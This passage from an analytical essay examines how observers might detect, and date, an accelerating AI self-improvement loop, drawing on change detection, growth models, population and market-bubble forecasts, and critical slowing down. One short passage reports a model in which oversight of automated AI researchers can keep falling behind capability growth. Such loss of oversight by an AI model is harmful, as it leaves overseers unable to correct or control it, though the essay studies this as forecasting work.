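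Another option is not to specify the acceleration in advance. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) uses confidence sequences, which are ranges of plausible values that stay valid however often someone checks them. The method guarantees an average time to a false alarm, but its guarantee on detection delay holds only if the record before the change is long enough to make the range narrower than the change itself. This again favours starting to monitor early, and it suggests that detecting a small shift in pace would need a long record from before the shift.

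Some speed-ups would escape all of these methods. Liang and colleagues show that a test can perform well only if the accumulated evidence grows faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. If the change fades so quickly that the nth observation adds evidence in proportion to 1/n, even the best test performs very badly. A burst of progress that dies away after AI takes over a few tasks could behave like this. A warning system could safely miss it, since no blow-up follows, but someone who wanted to know whether a loop had existed might never find out.

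### Noisy readings

The analysis so far has assumed that the observer sees every idea. In practice, people measure capability only occasionally, with some error, and look for an upward bend in the trend. The calculation below is the author's own and estimates how much this error shortens the warning.

Suppose someone measures software quality once a month, starting at onset, and each reading has an independent random error of σ = 0.1 in natural-log units, or about 10%. Software improves by about 17% a month at the starting pace, so the error equals roughly 20 days of progress. Under the basic equation, the logarithm of software quality follows

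ln A(t) = ln A(0) + g·t + (ε·g²/2)·t² + smaller terms

where g is the starting growth rate, 0.154 per month. Steady growth is a straight line on this scale, so the observer has to show that the coefficient of t² is above zero. With ε = 0.39 it equals 0.0046.

The precision of the estimate depends on whether the observer knows the baseline. With n evenly spaced readings over a time T, the variance of the estimated coefficient is

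- 5σ²/(nT⁴) if the observer already knows the starting level and pace
- 180σ²/(nT⁴) if the observer has to fit them from the same readings

The second variance is 36 times the first because a straight line fitted to a gently curving record follows most of the curve, leaving only small deviations. To keep the rates of false alarms and missed detections at 5% each, the true coefficient must be at least 3.29 times the standard deviation of its estimate. With monthly readings, n equals T in months, and solving for T gives 7.6 months if the observer knows the baseline and 15.6 months if not. The second time is longer by a factor of the fifth root of 36, or about two.

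The quadratic formula overestimates the longer delay, which would leave only one month before the blow-up. It understates the curvature late in the acceleration, when the smaller terms it omits have become large. After 15.6 months, the true curve is about 30 times higher than the quadratic one. With the full curve, the delay is 6.8 months with a known baseline and 10.8 months with a fitted one. An observer who has to fit the baseline still has almost six months left, though the pace has nearly tripled by then.

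These delays depend only weakly on how accurate or frequent the readings are. With a fitted baseline, the delay is 10.8 months. Doubling the error to 20% lengthens it to about 13 months, and weekly readings would shorten it to about 9 if their errors were independent. In AI the errors often would not be independent, because successive models are tested on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that overrates one model may overrate the next. More frequent testing would not remove these shared errors or show whether a bend in the trend comes only from the choice of scale.

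Random variation in progress is harder to average out than random measurement error, because a lucky month of research permanently raises capability and so lifts every later point on the curve, while a measurement error affects only one reading. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) adds random fluctuations to a model of self-improving AI and finds that moderate ones can make hyperbolic growth look exponential. In its simulations, large enough fluctuations could prevent a blow-up within any reasonable time.

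The same calculation gives a rough idea of the difference. If the readings are perfect but chance raises or lowers capability by about 10% each month, an observer who knows the baseline needs about ten months instead of 6.8, which leaves between six and seven months before the blow-up. This estimate ignores the effect of the shocks on the loop itself.

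## Acceleration that never reaches a blow-up

A countdown based on shrinking doubling times relies on the power law in the basic equation. Without that power law, shrinking doubling times show only that growth is super-exponential. Ord argues that most super-exponential loops would never blow up, because every pass around the loop takes time. If a loop never blows up, warning time has to be measured to a finite extreme, whose date is harder to work out.

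### The time to infinity

Suppose the rate of progress depends on capability through some function f, so that dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 gives the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

If f is always positive, capability blows up at t* if and only if the integral is finite. When f is a power of A, the integral is finite for every exponent above 1, so in the basic equation any lasting acceleration ends in a blow-up.

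Some functions accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. In Ord's main example, dA/dt = A · log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so doubling times shrink towards zero. But the time needed to reach a given capability is the integral of 1/(A · log A), which is log(log A). That also rises without limit, so capability never reaches infinity. The growth rate doubles at regular intervals, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling of the rate takes half as long as the last.

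Such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form more than twenty years ago, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow. Raising the logarithm to a power slightly above 1 brings back the blow-up, and if ideas get slightly harder to find, growth can fall below exponential.

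### Passes around the loop

Ord's stronger argument is that a feedback loop works in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI research one step can take months.

Let A_n be capability after n passes around the loop, and T_n the generation time of the nth pass. A finite number of passes, each adding a finite amount, can never produce infinity. A blow-up therefore needs infinitely many passes in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens exactly when two conditions hold:

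- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level

The size of each improvement has little effect on whether a blow-up occurs. If the nth pass takes 1/n months, the total time grows without limit, so there is no blow-up even if every pass multiplies capability A by 2^A. If the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A on each pass is enough for a blow-up.

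A blow-up requires passes through the feedback loop to keep getting shorter, but the basic equation doesn't make this explicit. If each pass doubles software quality and ε = 0.39, every pass has to take 24% less time than the last. If instead every pass takes three months, and successive passes improve software by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, three weeks and then eleven days. After a year, software is 32,768 times as good as at the start. If the pattern continues, doubling times approach zero but capability remains finite on every date.

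Ord gives a simpler example of growth that accelerates without a blow-up. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. An observer who saw only the first three months might still conclude that the growth was hyperbolic.

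### A fixed delay rules out the blow-up

Li and colleagues reach a similar result while keeping the power law. In their model, new software improves the research workforce only after a deployment delay D:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t−D))^λ

During any period of length D, the workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so its output is finite and the next period also starts from a finite level. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a blow-up at every value of r, including when ideas arrive at random.

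Growth would still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually multiplies by r every D months. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once that pattern holds, software that has doubled ten times reaches 20 doublings about six months later and 40 about six months after that. That is roughly the room for improvement Forethought guessed software has.

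The theorem applies only if all feedback passes through the delay. Training a new model takes months, but a company can improve the software tools around an existing model and use them the same day. Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements quickly while the model stays the same. If he is right, training new models still sets the long-run pace.

The delay also has to stay the same. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so developers could keep shortening both as progress speeds up. Its paper *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a rough spreadsheet model to estimate that retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Even with a 30-day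 run, the modeled explosion lasted more than seven months except at very extreme parameter values.

Forethought and Ord agree that training could get faster. But a blow-up would require training time to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely for any important part of AI research. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion.

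### When the extreme is a top speed

If generation times stop shrinking while each pass still improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate. Ord describes a possible sequence:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each pass, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Passes reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
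4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

A shortage of computing power could also limit how fast software progress becomes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which labour can only partly replace computing power. With one plausible setting and a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. Progress would approach that limit gradually. If the formula gives labour and computing power equal weight, multiplying labour by a thousand makes progress about ten times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress about 24 times as fast.

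When progress has a top speed instead of a blow-up, the warning is the time between the alarm and the moment progress reaches that speed. Suppose that the pace follows the basic equation until it reaches the top speed, and that the alarm comes 6.6 months after onset, as it did for 1% ideas.

| Top speed, relative to the starting pace | Months from onset to top speed | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|
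| 2 times | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 30 times | 16.1 | 9.5 |

A lower top speed is less dangerous, but it leaves less warning because progress reaches it sooner. In practice, the pace would probably level off gradually, which would delay both the top speed and the alarm.

A top speed also gives people more time before capability reaches its ceiling. If the top speed is ten times the starting pace, software doubles every two weeks once progress reaches it. If there is room for 40 doublings in total, about 31 remain at that point, and they take 14 months. In the basic equation, the blow-up comes less than two months after progress reaches the same pace. However, someone who started keeping records only after the acceleration ended would see a constant growth rate, with no sign that progress had once been slower.

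Nobody knows what level of capability an intelligence explosion would reach before it stopped. Ord argues that it could stop far below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks or silicon chips have lower limits, or because training data lack information about many fields. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of good data would slow the loop but not stop it. It notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce better data than humans do. This works best where a computer can check the answers. Ord thinks progress may stall in fields without such checks, even with unlimited computing power.

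### Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly

A measured quantity can also reach infinity without capability doing so. Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system has a 4% chance of failing in any hour of work, and this chance falls by one percentage point a month. The mean time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, then 50, then 100, and becomes infinite after four months, when the failure rate reaches zero. It follows a hyperbola to a blow-up, even though the chance of getting through an hour without failure has risen in a straight line from 96% to 100%.

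Ord compares this with a puzzle about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at a black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

The best-known measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord argues that this length could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test. Such a system might still be less creative than a person or learn less efficiently, and its reliability would not make passes around the research loop arbitrarily short. A steep rise in task length near the end of the scale could therefore be a false alarm about the loop, even if the measurements were accurate.

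A measure that goes to infinity still does so when plotted on a logarithmic scale, but converting it to a percentage score can make it level off at 100%. An observer who sees signs of a blow-up on one measure should therefore check whether the system is also close to a perfect score on a fixed set of tasks.

### What early measurements can establish

Whether a loop blows up depends on how it behaves all the way to infinity, but an observer has data on only part of the path. Returns that look too weak for a blow-up now could strengthen later, and strong returns could fade. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law. He still counts accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

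Comparing several growth laws shows how serious the problem is. Each accelerating law below starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and its growth rate initially rises as fast as ε = 0.39 implies. The delayed loop also assumes that software was growing steadily before the start.

| Growth law | Software quality after 6.6 months, relative to start | Pace after 12 months, relative to start | Months to a tenfold pace | Months to a blow-up |
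|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.8 | 1 | never | none |
| Basic equation | 3.6 | 3.6 | 15 | 17 |
| Growth rate rises with log A | 3.5 | 2.1 | 38 | none |
| Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month | 3.4 | 1.7 | 150 | none |
| Basic equation with a three-month delay | 3.3 | 1.7 | 36 | none |

After 6.6 months, all four accelerating laws are at least 19% ahead of steady growth, but they differ from one another by no more than 11%. An observer whose measurements have a 10% error could detect the acceleration well before they could tell which law it followed. An alarm at that point would be correct in all four cases, but the tenfold pace could be eight months or twelve years away.

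Later data separate the laws more clearly. After a year, progress would be 3.6 times as fast as at the start under the basic equation and at most about twice as fast under the others. But under the basic equation, progress would reach ten times its starting pace only three months later, so an observer who waits a year to identify the law loses most of the warning.

Information about the loop itself could help earlier. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning. If software doubled ever faster while a training run still took three months, the fixed-delay case would be more plausible. If training times were also falling quickly, a path close to the basic equation would be harder to rule out, but the reports could not show how far training times would eventually fall.

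### Acceleration can be dangerous without a blow-up

Ord accepts that speed alone can be dangerous, so a government may not need to know whether a blow-up is coming. In his example, capability grows 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate reaches 100% in the tenth. Progress is then ten times as fast as in the first month, and by the end of that month capability has grown 67-fold. This growth never blows up, yet it reaches the tenfold pace sooner than the basic equation does at its central values.

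*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, societies would have to make a series of hard-to-reverse choices quickly, including how to handle new weapons of mass destruction. Chan and colleagues also define an explosion by its speed, as years of AI progress within months or less. One of their proposals is a limit on how fast capabilities grow, which a regulator could apply without deciding which growth law is correct.

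Preventing the blow-up would not necessarily keep AI under control. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves more and more of its automated researchers from improving AI to overseeing it. At the central values, the blow-up would become exponential growth if the company moved 47% of them by the time capability had grown tenfold and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. But in another example, where oversight research faces steeper diminishing returns, capability eventually grows a hundredfold for every tenfold improvement in oversight, so oversight keeps falling further behind even though almost all the researchers end up working on it.

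These arguments justify acting on a well-supported alarm, since accelerating progress can do harm whether or not it ends in a blow-up. They do not show how urgent the response must be. Given the same early data, a measure that takes two years to put in place would be ready before the tenfold pace if the loop had a three-month delay, but would come far too late if the loop followed the basic equation.

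## Predicting the date of the blow-up

An observer who knows that growth is accelerating as the basic equation describes still cannot be sure when the blow-up will come. (A loop with a fixed delay has no blow-up to predict.) Future discoveries arrive partly by chance, and the observer can only estimate the loop's strength. More data improve that estimate but cannot remove the randomness in when discoveries arrive.

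### The range narrows only as the time runs out

Li and colleagues first consider an observer who knows every parameter, and prove that even this observer's relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks. Each idea multiplies the pace of research by the same factor, so the process after any idea is a faster copy of the whole process from the start. If the pace has doubled, the average remaining time is half what it was at the start, and so are the shortest and longest plausible remaining times.

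For ideas that double capability, with ε = 0.39, the time left averages 4.22 current doubling times. There is a 5% chance that it is below 2.15 doubling times and a 5% chance that it is above 7.10. (The smooth equation gave 3.7 because there the pace rises during a doubling, whereas here it rises only once the doubling is complete.)

| Doublings so far | Expected months to the next | Average months left | Range of months left (5% to 95%) |
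|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 3.3 to 10.8 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |

In every row the late end of the range is 3.3 times as far away as the early end. The standard deviation is always 37% of the average time left, and no forecasting method can have a smaller typical error than that.

In this model, a long wait doesn't make the next discovery any more likely to come soon. The average time left before the blow-up therefore stays at 19 months until the first doubling, and the forecast date slips by a day every day. When the doubling arrives, the average drops to 14.5 months, which brings the forecast date 4.5 months closer. The model predicts that the date will slip between discoveries, so a slipping date is weak evidence that the acceleration has stopped.

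### When a response has to start

Under the same distribution, the time left exceeds 2.15 current doubling times with 95% probability. A twelve-month response that must be ready with that probability therefore has to start while doublings still take at least 12/2.15 = 5.6 months on average. Someone who planned around the average time left, 4.22 doubling times, would wait until doublings took 2.8 months and would be too late more than half the time.

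Li and colleagues recommend tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date, because the forecast date keeps moving. The table gives their date ranges for four idea sizes, all starting from one doubling every 4.5 months. The last column applies their rule to a twelve-month response.

| Idea size | Average months to the blow-up | Range of months (5% to 95%) | Chance of a blow-up within a year | Doubling time at which the response must start, in months |
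|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero | 3.5 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% | 4.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% | 5.6 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% | 7.8 |

If progress comes in 1% steps, an observer who knows the parameters can predict from onset the date of the blow-up to within a few weeks. This precision is of little use for the twelve-month response, which would have to start just under four months after onset, because the test for acceleration takes 6.6 months on average. If progress comes in doublings or larger steps, the response would have to start before onset.

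Real discoveries also differ in size, which makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues show that, for a given average time to the blow-up at the current pace of discovery, the date is most predictable when all discoveries are the same size. In one family of distributions that they solve exactly, small discoveries are common and large ones are rare. Replacing equal doublings with such a mixture raises the standard deviation of the date from 37% to 49% of the average time left.

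### Uncertainty about the strength of the loop

All of these ranges assume that ε is known, but estimates of ε are poor. In the smooth equation, the time left at growth rate g is 1/(ε · g), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Suppose ε is uncertain and all values just above zero are about equally likely. The wait exceeds t when ε is below 1/(g · t), and for large t the probability of that is proportional to 1/t. This probability falls so slowly that the expected wait is infinite, even though a blow-up is certain for every positive ε. Li and colleagues prove the same result for their model, in which discoveries are random.

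They illustrate this with a probability distribution for r that matches one of the intervals estimated by Ho and Whitfill, from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait for the blow-up is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Waits between 10 and 20 years add about six months to the average. Waits between 20 and 40 years add about another six, as does each further doubling of the horizon, so the average is infinite.

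A planner should therefore use the median and a range, and ignore the average. By the author's calculation from the same distribution, the 5% to 95% range runs from about five months to almost 15 years. With ε known and ideas that double capability, chance alone gave a range of 10 to 32 months. Counting the 26% of cases with no blow-up, there is an even chance of a blow-up within about 27 months. Li and colleagues stress that their distribution is illustrative and that their results do not validate the interval behind it.

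An observer can learn ε as the acceleration proceeds, but most of the learning comes late. The following estimates are for 1% ideas and assume that the observer knows the old pace and sees every idea. When the alarm comes, the blow-up is about ten months away on average, but the observer's 90% range for the time left runs from about 5 to 26 months. By the time progress is five times as fast as at the start, the blow-up is a little over three months away, and the range has narrowed to between 2.7 and 4.2 months.

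Before the loop starts, the trend contains no information about the exponent ε, because every value of ε is compatible with the same steady growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a model in which AI improves exponentially until it matches human engineers and then takes over their work. Misjudging the gap between human and machine intelligence by a factor of ten shifts the predicted date of the blow-up by less than five years, because exponential growth closes such a gap in that time, but misjudging ε can shift the date by any amount. As a remedy, the paper suggests watching for a gradual transition, in which AI begins to speed up research before it matches people.

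### The population curve that ended in November 2026

The best-known attempt to date a blow-up from a growth curve is the 1960 fit to world population. Von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, used 24 estimates for the years from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people can cooperate, so a larger population may find better ways to support itself and grow faster. Their fitted curve puts the population, in billions, at

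N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The growth rate on this curve is almost proportional to the population, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.

The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years on either side. The exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. How seriously he meant the rest is less clear. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and defended the article in *Science* without ever breaking character. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the article was about how a population might regulate itself. The article did call for halving the birth rate.

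Von Foerster and his co-authors also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated the blow-up with the population figures of their time. Charlemagne would have been accurate to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining. As in the AI model, the estimate becomes more precise mainly because the date gets closer.

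Even those estimates assume that one growth law held throughout. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that the law changed around 1700. Population growth before then fits a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130, while growth from 1700 to 2000 fits one that reaches it in 2030. Someone with perfect records in 1700 could therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries too late, because they had no data on growth after industrialisation.

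According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the 1960 curve was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. The population was growing ahead of the curve, reaching 4.4 billion in 1980 when the curve gave 4.0 billion. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve caught up with the actual population around 1993, at roughly 5.5 billion. By 2010 the curve gave 11 billion, but the actual population was 7 billion.

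Accounts differ on when the failure became visible. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence from the late 1970s, and Yakovenko places it after 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still reported no clear deviation, though it used a later blow-up date. Part of the disagreement comes from watching different quantities. The population's growth rate fell below the curve's in the mid-1970s, by the author's calculation, and was about half the curve's in 1993. The population itself was still on the curve that year because faster growth in the 1960s had put it ahead, so someone who followed only the population would have noticed the change almost twenty years late.

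Growth slowed because families had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that possibility. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Hektoen International puts the population at 8.3 billion in March 2026 and cites a United Nations forecast that it will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The feedback weakened decades before the predicted blow-up date because of a change that population counts up to 1958 could not have revealed.

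*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola differently, as an approximation that holds only while the population has a small effect on its own growth rate. That effect is large close to the blow-up, so the approximation fails near the date it is used to predict.

Yakovenko predicts that the world's population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of blowing up. The population is already counted at 8.3 billion, although he fitted a World Bank series that runs slightly below the United Nations figures. Predicting where an acceleration will level off may be no easier than predicting when it would blow up.

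### Dating the end of market bubbles

Population data also show that very different blow-up dates can fit the same data. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and the physicist Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 with the blow-up date fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 and 2050. The fits were about equally good because a small change in the curve's shape, with the power-law exponent rising from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14, compensated for the twenty-year change in date.

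Sornette and his colleagues have tried to date the end of market bubbles more precisely by adding a second feature to the curve. In the model that Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette developed around 2000, traders imitate one another, and the risk of a crash rises as their behaviour becomes more uniform. Prices have to climb ever faster to compensate buyers for that risk. The model's formula, the log-periodic power law, gives the expected logarithm of the price P as

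ln P = B0 + B1 · x^m + B2 · x^m · cos(ω · ln x − φ)

where x is the time left until the critical date. B1 is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite at the critical date while its growth rate becomes infinite. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as the date approaches, each by the same factor. That factor is e^(2π/ω), or about 2.7 at a typical fitted value of ω.

The shrinking gaps between the waves' peaks are meant to show when the critical date will come. Suppose successive peaks come twelve months apart and then four months apart, and each later gap is also a third as long as the one before. The remaining gaps then add up to two months, which puts the critical date two months after the latest peak. The drawback of including the waves is that the formula then has seven adjustable parameters. The critical date is also only the most probable date for the end of the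 bubble, which may finish in a crash or a slow decline.

Sornette's group has published forecasts before the event, which makes its method easier to judge than one tested only on past crashes. The table compares four of these forecasts with what happened. The first three are by Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou, and the fourth is from *The Chinese Equity Bubble: Ready to Burst* (2009), by Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues.

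| Forecast made | Market | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | US shares | A rise until early 2003, then a severe fall lasting into the first half of 2004 | The S&P 500 index rose 26% during 2003 |
| 2003 | UK houses | A bubble that could burst before the end of 2003 | Prices kept rising until 2007 |
| 2005 | US houses | A turning point around mid-2006 | National prices peaked around mid-2006 |
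| July 2009 | Shanghai shares | A 60% chance of a turn on 17–27 July, and an 80% chance on 10 July–10 August | The index peaked on 4 August and lost 23% by the end of the month |

The American housing forecast was right a year ahead, when many economists doubted there was a bubble. The Shanghai peak fell eight days outside the narrow window but inside the wide one. The two earlier forecasts failed, though the one for US shares is a less direct test of dating a bubble's end, because the formula there described a decline, with waves getting longer instead of shorter.

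Four forecasts picked from many cannot establish a success rate. To prevent this kind of selection, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009. The group published a digital fingerprint of each forecast document and released the document itself about six months later, so nobody could quietly drop a failure or trade on the forecast. The second round identified seven bubbles but gave end dates for only four. The group sometimes found it easier to recognise an acceleration than to predict when it would end.

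Critics have questioned both the pattern and the dates. Chang and Feigenbaum (2006), in *A Bayesian analysis of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, examined American share prices before the October 1987 crash. When they left the probability of a crash out of the comparison, a model without waves explained the prices better. The data also contained almost no information about the frequency of the waves. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, studied eleven crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted parameters within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette considered typical of bubbles.

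A third criticism is that very different critical dates can fit the data almost equally well. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2013), Brée, Challet and Peirano showed that some combinations of parameters strongly affect how well the formula fits while others hardly matter, and that the critical date belongs to the second group. They tested the method on artificial data modelled on the 1987 Hong Kong crash and found that even this case was at the edge of what it could predict. They concluded that the published windows of dates were probably too narrow.

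Sornette and his colleagues replied in *Clarifications to questions and criticisms on the Johansen–Ledoit–Sornette financial bubble model* (2013) that several critics had misunderstood the theory or used outdated fitting methods. In the same year, Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula so that three parameters, rather than four, require a difficult numerical search. Their version usually has a single best fit when the model suits the data, and it shows how well each possible critical date fits. This answers the complaint that the fitting was unstable, but it cannot add information that the prices lack. If many dates fit about equally well, the end of the bubble is still undetermined.

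The theory does allow a bubble to end without a crash, but using this to defend the method makes failed forecasts harder to identify. The record better supports using the method as a sign that growth is unsustainable than using it to predict when that growth will end.

### Waves too small to help in AI

Li and colleagues' AI model repeats itself faster after every idea, so it can also produce such waves. They calculated the size of the waves by averaging over many possible histories, aligned so that all reach the blow-up at the same moment.

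If each idea doubles capability and ε = 0.39, the waves change the average rate of discovery by about 3 parts in 10^15, which is too little for any measurement of AI progress to detect. Their amplitude reaches 11% only if each idea makes research ten times as fast. At this ε, each idea would have to improve software about 370-fold to do that.

An observer also could not line up the histories, because that requires knowing the date of the blow-up in advance. Li and colleagues do not rule out larger waves along a single path, but random gaps between discoveries could easily look like waves. Fitting the bubble formula to a record of AI progress could therefore produce a precise date based on those random gaps.

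## Critical slowing down and where a growth loop shows it

Shrinking doubling times can reveal an acceleration only after it has begun. An earlier signal might be critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from shocks as it approaches some kinds of tipping point. An AI research loop could show this too, but only before its growth becomes self-sustaining.

### A ball in a flattening valley

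The position of a ball in a valley can represent the state of a system, such as the size of a fish population, and small random pushes can represent good and bad years. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after each push. If fishing slowly increases, the valley gets flatter and the hill on one side gets lower. The ball may still rest in nearly the same place, so the average population gives little warning. But the ball takes longer to return after each push, and it wanders further because new pushes arrive before it has recovered from old ones. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls away.

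*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) looked for this pattern in geological records of eight ancient climate shifts. Fluctuations became slower before all eight, though about half of the eight trends could have arisen by chance. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) set out the general theory. In its simulation of a harvested population, heavier harvesting made the fluctuations almost six times as large and raised the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90.

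Critical slowing down can warn of a tipping point only if the system approaches it gradually. A large enough push can send the ball over the hill while the valley is still deep, without any slowing down beforehand.

### From the valley to an equation

The simplest equation with such a tipping point is

dx/dt = μ − x²

where x is the state and μ describes the outside conditions. While μ is positive, x can rest at √μ, the bottom of the valley, or at −√μ, the top of the hill. To find the recovery rate, write x = √μ + y, where y is a small displacement from the bottom. Then

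dy/dt = −2√μ · y − y²

For small y the last term is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the rate 2√μ. As μ falls to zero, the valley bottom and the hilltop meet and the recovery rate reaches zero. Once μ is negative, there is no equilibrium. The state then accelerates toward minus infinity and reaches it in a finite time, much as capability blows up in the basic equation when ε = 1.

The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of μ, so most of the slowing comes late. If μ falls steadily, the rate has only halved after three quarters of the time to the tipping point. But the square of the rate falls linearly, so an observer who could measure the rate accurately could extrapolate its square to zero and estimate when the tipping point will come.

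Few people can push a lake or a climate and time its recovery, but natural shocks provide similar information. If random shocks of strength σ arrive continually, then

- the variance of the state is σ² / (2 · rate)
- the correlation between two readings taken Δt apart is e^(−rate · Δt)

When the recovery rate halves, the variance doubles and a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.71. Bigger shocks also raise the variance, but in this model they don't raise the correlation, so a rise in both is better evidence of slowing recovery than a rise in variance alone.

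Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, explain that these formulas hold only if the shocks vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system recovers much faster than conditions change. They also show that unrelated fluctuations can hide the signal. Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance has grown by 50%. If the measurement contains only the part of the system that is losing stability, the alarm comes when μ has fallen to 44% of its starting value. If the measurement also contains stable fluctuations with ten times the variance, the alarm comes only when μ has fallen to about 2%.

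Variance and correlation can also give a false alarm. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, study a two-variable system whose underlying recovery rates never change. By altering how the variables influence each other, they raise the variance about a thousandfold and the correlation to 0.9997. Someone monitoring only those two statistics would conclude that a tipping point was near.

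### Hyperbolic growth has no valley

All of this requires a stable state that the system is losing. A loop already in hyperbolic growth has none. Take two copies of the basic equation, dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with a small difference δ between them. Subtracting one from the other gives

dδ/dt = (1+ε) · c · A^ε · δ

Capability grows at the rate c · A^ε, so the difference grows 1+ε times as fast in percentage terms. The difference increases as A^(1+ε), and its share of capability increases as A^ε, in proportion to the pace of progress. A company that is 1% ahead at the start will be 2% ahead when the pace has doubled and 10% ahead when it has risen tenfold. At the central values its lead stays at about two days, and the percentage grows because each day brings more progress than the last.

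A shock to such a loop does not fade, because nothing pulls capability back. The same holds for the random discoveries that Li and colleagues model. Variance and autocorrelation computed from a record of this growth would be misleading. Even under steady exponential growth, a 1% fluctuation gets larger in absolute terms as capability rises, so rising variance in the raw figures is not evidence of an approaching threshold.

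### Loop gain below 1

Before growth sustains itself, shocks can die out. Let k be the loop gain, the share of an improvement that returns as further improvement after one pass around the loop. (This k is not the constant in E = kA.) A shock of size 1 returns as k after one pass, k² after two and k³ after three. If k is below 1, these returns fade, and the shock and all its returns add up to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

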